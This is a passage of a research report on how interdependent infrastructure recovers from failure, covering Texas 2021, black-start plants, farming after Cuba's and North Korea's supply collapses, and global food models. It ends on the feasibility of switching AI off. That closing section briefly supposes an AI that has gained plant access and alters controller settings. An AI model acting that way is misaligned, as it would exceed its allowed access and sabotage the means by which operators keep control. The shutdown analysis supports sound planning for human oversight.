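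Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody lost power for long. But they had to spare the critical circuits and keep at least a quarter of demand in reserve for the automatic relays, which left too few circuits to rotate. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. ERCOT was able to order the last customers reconnected just before midnight on 17 February, as the weather warmed and generators returned.

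### Black-start plants inside the loop

If the grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have had to restart it from 28 black-start generating units. At about 1:45 am on 15 February, six of them were out of action or could not produce their full output. Over the whole cold spell, 82 percent of the 28 broke down, lost output or failed to start at least once. Texas RE's *FERC NERC Blackstart Study Report* (2024), a presentation by the body that enforces grid standards in Texas, describes that 82 percent only as "unavailable", which makes the outages sound worse than they were at any one moment.

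All 28 plants used gas as their main fuel, although some could also burn oil. Fuel problems affected 39 percent of them. The plants that were supposed to break the mutual dependence between electricity and gas therefore relied on gas themselves.

FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) mentions in a footnote that the simulations ERCOT used to check its restart plan assume an uninterrupted gas supply during the blackout. They can show only that ERCOT has enough black-start plants if gas keeps flowing, and the gas supply had just been interrupted. Some owners have since told investigators that they keep enough oil on site to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours. FERC and NERC recommend, but do not require, that owners prove these plants can start entirely on oil, and that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart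 plan that lists which gas facilities get power first. Meanwhile, the number of plants offering to provide black starts in Texas has fallen.

Texas has closed some of the gaps. By April 2022 it had adopted a map of the gas and electricity facilities that depend on one another, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022), an update by FERC and NERC on the response to the crisis. The update also lists proposed links of 2,000 megawatts to the eastern US grid and 1,500 megawatts to the western one. In 2021 Texas could import at most 1,220 megawatts, while the two neighboring grid operators together imported nearly 13,000 and needed far smaller power cuts. The proposed links would have covered less than a fifth of the worst shortfall in Texas, but they could help much more in a restart, because a small outside supply can start larger plants. After another winter storm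 in December 2022, regulators decided to check black-start plants in the rest of the country too, according to Texas RE's *Blackstart Capability Study*.

### Telephones that need the grid they help restart

Electricity and communications also need each other to restart, which slowed Spain's recovery from its 2025 blackout. Janak, Chee and colleagues (2021) call this a "chicken or the egg" problem in *Talking After Lights Out*. Many utilities communicate with their substations over lines rented from internet providers, which the blackout may also have disabled. Voice calls matter most after a blackout, even on grids with extensive remote control.

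The paper came out of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to prepare for a cyberattack that blacks out a large region and keeps interfering with repairs. Janak and colleagues designed a temporary network that crews can take to substations by road or air. Each substation gets a small computer, radio equipment and telephones in a weatherproof case. At first, the control centre may only be able to broadcast instructions by shortwave radio. As the cases connect to one another, substations get a slow connection to the control centre and can eventually make ordinary calls. Each case also runs its own telephone exchange, so staff at one substation can still call one another if the rest of the network fails.

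The design assumes that some of the grid's equipment is under the attacker's control, so crews connect a device to the temporary network only after someone has inspected it. This is one of the few recovery plans written for an attack that continues during the recovery, though inspecting every device would slow the restart.

DARPA tested successive versions of the network in exercises on Plum Island, New York, where teams practised recovering a grid from a simulated attack. Janak and colleagues do not report how long the teams took or compare them with teams using ordinary equipment. The exercises are therefore evidence that people can set up and use such a network, but not that it shortens a blackout. Some features were never used outside the laboratory, including a device meant to protect equipment from attacks inside a substation. Participants replaced the network's built-in chat program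 with one they already knew, a small sign that people under pressure prefer familiar tools.

A company can create the same circular dependency among its own systems. On 4 October 2021, a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres and took its services offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote the next day that the outage had also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to repair it. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The New York Times reported that some employees could not get into offices because their badges no longer opened the doors. Mechanical keys would have opened them, but intruders could steal the keys.

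### When a loop can restart

Engineers can draw these dependencies as a directed graph, in which each point is a system and an arrow from A to B means that B needs A. A loop exists wherever the arrows lead from a system back to itself. If every system in a loop has stopped, and each needs the one before it in order to start, none can restart, because the first would need a supplier that was already running. Somebody has to break the loop with a stored supply, an outside source or a manual substitute. Oil tanks at a black-start plant are a stored supply, and the French power lines were Spain's outside source.

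Whatever breaks the loop must also last until the normal supply returns. If the other systems restart one after another, its endurance time E must cover all their restart times:

E ≥ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

Most systems belong to several loops, each with its own deadline. The example below has two loops. Its numbers are invented, except for the 72 hours of oil, which is the low end of the range reported in Texas.

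| System | What it needs | Endurance time | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gas or oil, and communications | 72 hours of oil at black-start plants | 30 hours to reach gas facilities and fuel depots |
| Gas | Electricity | None | 24 hours after electricity returns |
| Communications | Electricity or diesel | 48 hours of diesel | Immediate |
| Fuel delivery | Electricity at the depots, and communications | None | 12 hours after electricity returns |

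The grid collapses at hour 0, and operators immediately start the black-start plants on oil. Electricity reaches the gas facilities and fuel depots at hour 30. Trucks bring diesel to the telephone exchanges at hour 42, six hours before the exchanges' tanks would run dry. Gas reaches the large power stations at hour 54, when the black-start plants still have 18 hours of oil, and the region recovers.

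Suppose instead that the telephone exchanges have 40 hours of diesel rather than 48. They shut down at hour 40, and the operators lose the small grid they have built because they can no longer coordinate supply and demand. The trucks arrive two hours later and the telephones work again, but the operators have to start over. The black-start plants have only 32 hours of oil left, less than half their original supply, and a second attempt needs 54 hours to bring the gas back. The oil runs out 22 hours too early, so the recovery fails because of a two-hour gap in telephone service.

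Hand pumps at the depots would be a cheap way to prevent this. Fuel delivery would no longer depend on electricity, so trucks could leave at once and reach the exchanges at hour 12, long before the diesel ran out. A planner who looked only at power stations would probably not think to buy the pumps.

### Water, telephones and hospitals

Water supplies, hospitals and nursing homes depend on the same loops. In Texas, over 14 million people in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio had to boil their drinking water because pipes had burst and power cuts had lowered the pressure in the mains. Denton lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to its water pumps and nursing homes, according to FERC and NERC. A hospital's own generators don't protect it from losing its water supply. St David's South Austin Medical Center lost water pressure during the crisis and then lost its heating,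 because its boiler needed city water, and it had to move some patients elsewhere.

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, leaving many communities without electricity for months. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households and found that by the end of the year the average household had gone twelve weeks without electricity, more than nine without water and about six without a mobile signal. About a third of the deaths that households reported after the storm followed delays or interruptions in medical care. In some places, water and mobile service evidently worked before grid power returned, and generators brought from outside the island are a likely reason. Those generators might not have come if the failure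 had also hit the mainland.

Leonardo Dueñas-Osorio and Alexis Kwasinski tried to measure such dependence directly after Chile's 2010 earthquake by comparing how quickly each service returned in different regions. If two services recover in step, one may need the other to work, whereas a delay between them may mean they share resources such as repair crews or roads. Fixed and mobile telephones were the most closely linked, followed by telephones and electricity. Water had weaker links to both. The method cannot prove dependence, because an earthquake that damages power lines and telephone masts in the same town will make both services recover late even if neither needs the other.

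### What network models leave out

The best-known mathematical model of interdependent networks gives alarming results. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published it in 2010. In their model, every point in one network, such as a power station, needs a partner in another network, such as a communications node, and it also needs a connection to the main body of its own network. Points fail at random, their partners fail too, and the failures pass back and forth until they stop. If links are random and each point has k of them on average, a single network falls apart once the surviving fraction drops below

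1 / k.

For two networks that need each other, the threshold is about

2.46 / k.

With four links per point, a single network holds together until 75 percent of its points have failed, but a pair of interdependent networks collapses completely after about 39 percent of the points in one of them fail.

Real networks are less fragile than those in the simple model. A telephone exchange has batteries, so it doesn't fail when its power does, and a substation that loses its telephone line goes on supplying customers, as Ukraine's distributors found when they lost their control systems. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme case, closer connections made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to stop a failure from spreading. But both models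 are about how failures spread, and are little help in estimating how long a restart takes.

Restoration models calculate where to send repair crews so that the most customers get power back soonest. Nazari and colleagues note that these models assume planners can observe the whole system and already know what has broken. Planners would lack this information after a blackout that also cut off telephone service.

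Such models also usually leave out improvisation, so they underestimate what people can do. During the Texas crisis, utilities and grid operators took several steps that nobody could have predicted from written dependencies. Two utilities in the neighbouring grid contacted gas companies before or during the cuts, then either left the companies' circuits on or checked that the companies had their own generators. Another grid operator delayed restricting electricity exports to its neighbours because its staff knew the neighbours were in trouble, and a third shut down some wind farms to free capacity on crowded power lines.

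Models can also produce results that are too optimistic, because they include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. A dependency graph drawn in January 2021 from the Texas utilities' lists of critical customers would have left out most of the gas facilities. People can work around a missing dependency once they discover it, but the utilities that spared gas companies from power cuts needed a working telephone and somebody who knew whom to call.

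## Farming without industrial supplies in Cuba and North Korea

If electricity and gas stayed off for more than a planting season, farmers would run out of diesel, fertiliser and spare parts, even on undamaged farms. Cuba and North Korea lost much of their supply of all three when Soviet support ended around 1991. Their experience is the best modern evidence on whether older methods can feed a country that has relied on industrial farming. It is weaker evidence about a loss of automation, because many of their tractors stood idle for lack of fuel and parts.

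### Cuba

Cuban farming in the 1980s was highly industrial. Most tractors, harvesters, fertiliser and pesticides came from the Soviet Union and its allies, according to Horizonte Cubano's *An Examination of Cuba’s Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)*, and farmers also relied on imported seed for many crops. Food First's *Cuba's New Agricultural Revolution* (2013) reports that industrial farming had sped up migration to the towns, which would have left fewer people in the countryside who could farm by hand.

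Cuba's industrial farm supplies fell sharply within about three years. *Economic Reform and Repeasantization in Post-1990 Cuba* reports that imports fell by roughly 75 percent between 1990 and 1993, and economic output by 35 percent. Imports of fertiliser and pesticides dropped by about 80 percent, and farms got about half as much fuel. Cuba had also bought about half its food abroad and could no longer afford much of it. SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*, a wiki article, quotes an estimate that farm output was 54 percent lower in 1994 than in 1989.

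*Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* reports that people surveyed in Havana and Cienfuegos ate 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 and 1,863 in 1993, a drop of 36 percent. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* reports a 40 percent fall in food energy available per person.

Cuban farmers trained oxen to replace tractors, and the number of working oxen roughly doubled during the 1990s. City residents grew vegetables on vacant lots, often in raised beds of compost because the ground was paved or full of rubble. In 1993 the government turned many of the big state farms into cooperatives, and a year later it let farmers sell surplus food at market prices. These reforms coincided with the new methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the later recovery came from oxen and compost and how much from farmers having a reason to grow more.

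Cuba avoided mass starvation. Death rates rose modestly among elderly people but stayed low for women and children, who had first claim on scarce goods under a rationing system that covered everyone. The shortages still did serious harm. Kirkpatrick (1997) reports that more than 50,000 people developed nerve disorders that damaged their sight, hearing or ability to walk.

People disagree about how well Cuba recovered. Monthly Review's *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012) calls it a world-class case of ecological farming and reports that food output per person grew by 4.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2005. That growth started from a very low base. If output has halved, ten years of growth at that rate bring it back to only about three-quarters of its old level. Older methods helped Cubans through the shortage, but the country went on importing most of its food. The imported share was already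 80 percent before the COVID-19 pandemic and has since risen to nearly all primary foods, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Cuba faced agricultural crisis due to the shortages of seeds, fertilizer* (2023). A farmer in Artemisa told the publication that there was no fuel and they had to plough with oxen.

### North Korea

North Korea was less able than Cuba to farm without industrial supplies. Its growing season is short and most of its land is mountainous, so the government had pursued self-sufficiency by farming a small area intensively, using large amounts of fertiliser and electric pumps to irrigate the rice. Around 1991 the Soviet Union stopped selling to it on easy terms. By 1993 imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s average, according to Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who wrote a history of the famine that followed.

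In a study of North Korea's rural energy supply, James Williams, David von Hippel and Peter Hayes described a circular dependency much like the one in Texas. Mines needed electricity to produce coal, power stations needed the coal, and the railways that delivered it ran largely on electricity. Fertiliser plants needed both coal and electricity. By the mid-1990s farmers were using a small fraction of the fertiliser they had used in 1990, and most tractors were out of action.

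North Korea probably harvested between 4 and 6 million tonnes of grain a year before the crisis, though the figure is uncertain because officials exaggerated harvests. Floods in 1995 and 1996 and a drought in 1997 came on top of the shortage of supplies. A United Nations mission estimated the 1997 harvest at about 2.7 million tonnes, when the country needed more than 4.5 million. By the government's figures, the average public ration fell from 450 grams of grain a day in 1994 to 128 grams, or about 450 kilocalories, in 1997. People also ate wild plants, grew food on private plots and bought it in markets that the state barely tolerated.

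The government sent students and soldiers to plant and harvest by hand, and farms used oxen more. This replaced some of the tractors' work but none of the fertiliser.

Estimates of deaths from the North Korean famine range from 240,000 to about 3.5 million, in a population of roughly 22 million. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used census data to produce the lowest estimate, 240,000 to 420,000. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West had earlier estimated 600,000 to a million. The highest figures come from interviews with refugees in China and probably exaggerate the national toll, because many of the refugees had fled the north-east, where the famine was worst. The census data may be unreliable because they came from the North Korean government, but a toll of 1 to 5 percent of the population seems most likely.

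Government decisions made North Korea's famine deadlier. Haggard and Noland argue that the state cut grain deliveries to the north-east and then reduced its own food purchases once foreign aid began to arrive in 1995. The aid eventually fed about a third of the population. Cuba's government spread its shortage more evenly and allowed food markets sooner. Farms, ships and fertiliser plants elsewhere in the world were still working, and both countries could draw on them.

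### How many people depend on synthetic nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops can't use it in that form. In the Haber–Bosch process, used commercially since 1913, factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, under high pressure to make ammonia. Nearly all nitrogen fertiliser is made from this ammonia.

The scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40 percent of the people alive around 2000 depended on this process for their food. He calculated how much of the nitrogen in harvested crops came from factories, and from that how much dietary protein depended on it. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share of people at 48 percent in 2008. If it is still about half, more than 4 billion people now depend on synthetic nitrogen.

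Closing the factories would not necessarily starve 4 billion people, because both estimates are based on current diets. Farmers now feed a great deal of grain to animals, and people would need much less grain if they ate it themselves. Farmers could also plant more beans and peas, whose roots house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air.

### Two models of farming without industry

Most estimates of how a global loss of industry would affect harvests come from researchers connected with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Its co-founder, David Denkenberger, co-authored all the models described here, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

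In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues present the simpler model, which assumes that yields return to pre-industrial levels. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40 percent below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70 percent below it. From these figures and later growth in yields, they estimate that yields would fall by 60 percent. They also assume that people stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel, and halve post-harvest losses, which are now 35 percent of food. They conclude that farms could then meet 115 percent of human food needs.

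That conclusion looks too optimistic even on the paper's own figures, which put current food production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry matter a year and human consumption at 1.5 billion. A 60 percent loss would leave about 1.5 billion tonnes of production. Even if halved, waste would take another 17.5 percent of that, leaving 1.25 billion tonnes, or about 84 percent of human consumption. The paper doesn't show how the 115 percent figure was calculated.

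Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, used current data instead. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and compared yields of four crops, which together supply 57 percent of the calories people eat, in places that use different amounts of nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. They also allowed for climate and soil. Their model predicts an average yield of

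Y = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ),

where each x is an input or a local condition and each b measures its effect. Because of the exponential, removing an input multiplies the yield by a fixed factor. If losing irrigation and losing machinery each cut a crop's yield by 40 percent, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent.

In the model's first year, farmers have no electric irrigation pumps, but they can still run their machines on stored fuel. The world holds diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser stocks cover about 12 percent of normal use. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle. One animal for every five hectares supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, compared with roughly 70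 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen now.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* predicts losses of up to 75 percent in parts of Central Europe, but an average of about 26 percent in Africa, where many farmers already use few inputs.

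Moersdorf and colleagues expect the true losses to be larger. They had no suitable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge, and their model overestimates low yields, which matter most after a collapse. They also assume that people can make and distribute enough hand tools. The model oddly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides. This probably reflects poor data and may partly explain why the estimated loss for rice is small. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (2025) estimates losses of up to 40 percent across staple crops, which is in the same range.

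### Who could eat if food could move

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the 2025 grain harvest at about 3 billion tonnes. At about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, that is roughly 3,400 kilocalories a day for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. Oil crops, roots, sugar and other food crops add perhaps 2,000 more, for a total of 5,400. *Breakfast for Eight Billion*, in The New Atlantis, puts average consumption at only about 3,000, including meat and milk. Much of the difference goes to animals and fuel. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that animals ate 36 percent of the world's crop calories and another 9 percent went to biofuel and other industrial uses.

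Suppose that people take over all of these crops. If C is the present output per person, y the loss of yield, s the share that farmers keep for seed and working animals, w the share wasted, and D what a person needs, the fraction of people the harvest could feed is

C(1 − y)(1 − s)(1 − w) / D.

The table uses 5,400 kilocalories for C and 10 percent for s. D is 2,100 kilocalories, a common planning figure for emergency rations. For simplicity, each row applies the same yield loss to every crop.

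| Yield loss | If people halve waste to 17.5% | If waste stays at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (worst crop in the first year) | 2,530 kcal each, enough for everyone | 1,990 kcal, enough for 95% |
| 48% (worst crops from the second year) | 2,080 kcal, enough for 99% | 1,640 kcal, enough for 78% |
| 60% (pre-industrial yields) | 1,600 kcal, enough for 76% | 1,260 kcal, enough for 60% |

At the second year's yields, the world could just about feed itself if everyone shared the harvest and wasted little. With pre-industrial yields and today's waste, 3.3 billion people would have no food. Grazing animals and fish would add some food to these totals, and existing stocks would help at first.

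Redirecting crops matters as much as the yields do. If animals and biofuel plants still took 45 percent of the harvest, the 2,080 kilocalories in the middle row would fall to about 1,150, plus a little meat and milk. To free up the feed, people would have to slaughter most farm animals within months and preserve the meat without refrigerators. Owners might refuse, or keep feeding animals because they expect the power to return. Pausing biofuel production is easier to arrange in advance. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign for a rule that would automatically pause American biofuel production during a global food shock.

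### Distribution, animals, seed and labour

Even if the world harvested enough food for everyone, whole continents could go short. Cole and colleagues estimate that, without industry, North America could produce 5,500 kilocalories a day per person and Oceania 7,400, but Europe only 1,300 and Africa 1,800. Africa's farms would lose the least output, but the continent would still go hungry because it produces too little for its population. Cole and colleagues propose using wind-powered ships to move 440 million people to where the food is. They left politics out of their study, and the receiving countries seem very unlikely to agree. Shipping grain would be easier, but most countries would probably lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports, and frightened governments might ban exports.

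Moving grain the last hundred kilometres over land could be as difficult as shipping it across the ocean. A city of 10 million people needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, at 0.6 kilograms per person, which 300 large lorries could deliver. If ox carts brought the grain from 100 kilometres away, each carrying one tonne and covering 25 kilometres a day, a round trip would take eight days. The city would need 48,000 carts, as well as feed for the oxen on the journey.

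It is uncertain whether the world has enough draft animals. Cole and colleagues count 1.4 billion cattle, one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, which would be ample if each worked 7.4 hectares, as a typical pre-industrial animal did. However, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, estimate that existing animals could work a little over 700 million hectares of current cropland, about 40 percent of the area in Cole's calculation. Their scenario includes a severe nuclear winter, so an automation failure would be less demanding. Even so, headcounts overstate the supply of draft animals, because many cattle are calves or dairy cows that have never pulled anything. Farmers would also need harnesses, ploughs and people who know how to train oxen.

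Most corn farmers would also have trouble saving seed, because they plant hybrids, which yield well for one season but whose seed produces uneven and usually weaker plants. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there may be too little seed from traditional varieties to plant all current cropland. Wheat and rice farmers can save seed more easily, though breeders developed many modern varieties for fields with plenty of fertiliser.

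Farm work also comes in short bursts, so the number of workers depends on the busiest weeks. If a crop covers A hectares, a worker can harvest r hectares a day, and the grain must be in within d days, the number of workers needed is

N = A / (rd).

American farmers harvest about 15 million hectares of wheat a year. A person with a sickle can cut about a tenth of a hectare a day, so harvesting the whole crop in 20 days would take 7.5 million reapers, several times the country's whole farm workforce. An automation failure would free enough office workers to do this work, but they would be slow and sore at first, and they would have to live near the fields.

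### Is the 1950s economy a better comparison?

Tractors, lorries and factories would still exist after a loss of automation, so a pre-industrial economy may be the wrong comparison. Rich countries in the 1950s ran tractors, oil refineries and fertiliser plants with little automation and no AI. If people could run today's machines the same way, they would keep most of the advantages of industrial farming.

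The first year in Moersdorf's model roughly matches these conditions, since tractors still run but electric irrigation stops and little fertiliser is available. In the table above, even the worst crop loss for that year leaves enough food for nearly everyone. The same conditions could continue into later years if people kept the refineries producing diesel. Running a fraction of the fertiliser plants would restore more than that fraction of the lost yield, because the first few kilograms of nitrogen on a nitrogen-poor field raise the yield more than the last few do.

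Farming at 1950 yields could not feed today's population. *The Contributions of Muscle and Machine Work to Land and Labor Productivity* (Steenwyk, Heun and colleagues, 2022) found that people and animals still did about 80 percent of the physical work on the world's farms in 1950. Each hectare of cropland supplied about 1.7 million kilocalories of food that year, and this nearly tripled by 2012. The 1950 yield was enough for the 2.5 billion people alive then, but on today's roughly 1.7 billion hectares it would give each of 8.3 billion people about 970 kilocalories a day.

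The world produced about 4 million tonnes of nitrogen fertiliser in 1950 and now uses nearly 30 times as much. Modern ammonia plants are also far larger, and the flow through their high-speed compressors can violently reverse before an operator can react. The plants therefore need some automatic control, but a simple controller with fixed settings is enough, as it was in the large plants of the 1960s. Whether people could run modern plants after an automation failure depends on whether these basic controls still work without the failed software.

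The share of American workers who farm has also fallen, from about one in eight in 1950 to fewer than one in fifty now. But fewer people would need to learn farm work if the machines still ran. A combine harvester can cut about 40 hectares of wheat a day, so about 19,000 combines and drivers could bring in the American wheat harvest, which would take 7.5 million people with sickles. Many newer combines can't run if the computer that controls the engine fails, so farmers would have to bypass it or bring older machines back into use.

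## Switching AI off

A common reply to warnings about dangerous AI is that somebody could switch it off. In a 2016 interview with *WIRED*, Barack Obama half-jokingly recommended keeping somebody close to the power cord. Switching the AI off would work only if people could reach every copy of it. They would also have to do without the work it was doing, which depends on manual fallback.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes Theodore Kaczynski's argument that people would eventually depend on machines too much to turn them off. Kaczynski was a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people during a 17-year campaign. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running became too complex for people to make. Turning the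 machines off would then "amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Joy, who found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people have lost the ability to do the work themselves. A society that let machines make nearly all its decisions could still survive without them if enough people could make tolerable decisions in their place. He offered no way to tell how close a society is to losing that ability.

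Dependence can make a shutdown a bad choice long before it amounts to suicide. Suppose officials think there is a probability q that an AI will cause harm H. A shutdown would prevent the harm with probability s, but would itself cause damage D. It reduces the expected harm only if

q > D / (sH).

If H is 100, s is 0.5 and D is 1, officials should act once they think the danger is more than 2 percent likely. If dependence raises D to 20, they need to be more than 40 percent sure, and they may not be that sure until the harm has begun. Once D exceeds 50, a shutdown does more harm than good even if the danger is certain. A working fallback lowers D, so officials can act on weaker evidence.

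### The Italian ban on ChatGPT, 2023

Interruptions of AI services give some idea of how large D is. From 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on the chatbot. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, they compared the recorded activity of users in Italy and nearby countries.

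*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a developer published a new release of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The figure covers only developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on the site did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for much longer.

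| Analysis | Developers | Period | Result during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Main comparison: two working days before and two after | Releases down by about half for those listing an organisation |
| Revised version, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | Little overall change for experienced developers; more activity from less experienced ones |
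| Longer study, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Coding activity down 6.4 percent |

The longer study is probably the best guide to a ban lasting weeks, because much programming work takes longer than four days. The 6.4 percent loss in that study was modest. Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less during the ban, which would harm their work more in the long run than in the first month.

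The studies have conflicting results for beginners. In the revised analysis, less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to be active on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors because they could not spot them, and cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong. In the longer study, beginners gained the most productivity from having access. The results may differ because the studies ran for different lengths of time or because they used different measures. The revised analysis recorded only whether someone was active on a given day, not how much they did.

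All three studies describe an early stage of adoption, when ChatGPT was about five months old. Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. Many people also seem to have evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such evasion had distorted their results and concluded that it probably had little effect. Even so, anyone planning a shutdown may have to enforce it against the AI's users as well as the AI.

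### Outages since 2025

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a University of Cambridge preprint, describes a register of AI outages since January 2025. By mid-October 2026 the register listed 709 disruptions of one to 24 hours at 17 AI model providers, slightly more than one a day. People therefore have plenty of experience of losing one AI service for a few hours.

Wu used these outages to study automated traders on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that can also run programs. The traders' programs make money, for example, by exploiting price differences between exchanges. The ledger records when a trader releases a new program and when an existing one trades, so Wu could check separately whether an AI outage stopped traders from building programs or from running them.

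An eight-hour AI outage slowed the building of new trading programs. About a third fewer traders than usual released one that day. The number was again about a third below normal two days later and rebounded on the third day, presumably as traders finished postponed work. On Base, a related network, traders created about a quarter fewer programs during hours when OpenAI's services were down. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate on both networks. These programs have to react within milliseconds, while a request to an AI model in a data centre takes several seconds, so traders can't rely on such a model for each trade.

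Existing programs may eventually stop working, though. Wu notes that traders must keep revising their programs as exchanges change. A program therefore has its own endurance time, and trading that continues through a one-day outage could stop during one that lasts several months. Most other software also needs repairs eventually, especially when somebody discovers a security flaw.

Traders may also have switched to another company's AI during an outage, which the ledger would not show. They could not do that if every AI service stopped at once. A simultaneous outage is more likely than one would expect from the number of AI companies, because they share infrastructure. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other online services.

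Some workers keep part of the benefit of AI after it stops working. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept up their faster pace, probably because they had learned from its suggestions. This result is more encouraging than those for programmers who let AI write their code, and it may depend on the staff having handled the conversations themselves.

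*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study in which heavy users in South Korea were asked to give up AI chatbots for four working days. Ten people completed the study, most of them students. They went back to search engines, asked other people for help and accepted rougher writing. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several had underestimated how long tasks would take, and an English teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime. Others postponed tasks until the study was over or dropped them. Some said they understood their work better because they had to reason it through themselves.

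Postponing work makes sense when the AI will be back on Friday, but it would not help in a permanent shutdown. The diaries may also understate dependence. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. A shutdown would be hardest for people like her, who have never learned to do a task without AI.

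### How much work depends on AI now

Figures on adoption overstate dependence, because many people who use AI could do the same work more slowly without it. Suppose a fraction u of workers use AI, and that it raises their output by a fraction g. If they can all go back to their old methods, losing it lowers total output by

ug / (1 + ug).

Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers used AI at work. Wu cites studies in which AI helped programmers complete about a quarter more tasks. If every user gained that much, losing AI would cut knowledge workers' output by about 16 percent. That would severely disrupt business, but people could use the remaining 84 percent of capacity for essential work.

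This estimate may be too high, because many of the people in the survey probably used AI only occasionally and gained much less than a quarter. It may also be too low, because both inputs predate the current generation of AI agents, which can complete longer tasks without help. The formula also fails for work that AI does entirely by itself. If no one at a company knows how to do a job, switching AI off cuts output from that job to zero until the company finds someone who does.

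The physical economy probably depends on AI much less than offices do. A plant's basic control loops, which keep a temperature or pressure at its target, generally run on conventional controllers. Companies have mostly added AI on top of these controllers to predict breakdowns or suggest better settings. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI had run part of a chemical plant by itself for 35 days, which Yokogawa called a world first.

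Controllers commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years. If each lasts 20 years, about 80 percent of those in use in 2026 would still be conventional even if every controller installed since 2022 had been an AI system. Companies can add AI to an old plant faster than they replace its controllers, but staff can go back to the original controllers if these are left in place. When Google gave an AI direct control of cooling in some of its data centres in 2018, operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Doing so would use more electricity but still keep the computers cool.

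Most plants would therefore probably keep working after a shutdown confined to AI, though this is only an inference from the age of equipment. Some might still lack instructions. Norsk Hydro's extrusion presses were undamaged in 2019, but operators couldn't use them without knowing what customers had ordered. A factory that relies on AI to schedule production or order parts could have the same problem.

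An AI that had gained access to a plant could also change the conventional controllers' settings. Switching the AI off would not undo those changes, so engineers would have to check the controllers and reload them from clean copies. Without those copies, even a plant with entirely conventional equipment might be unsafe to run.

### Options for a global shutdown

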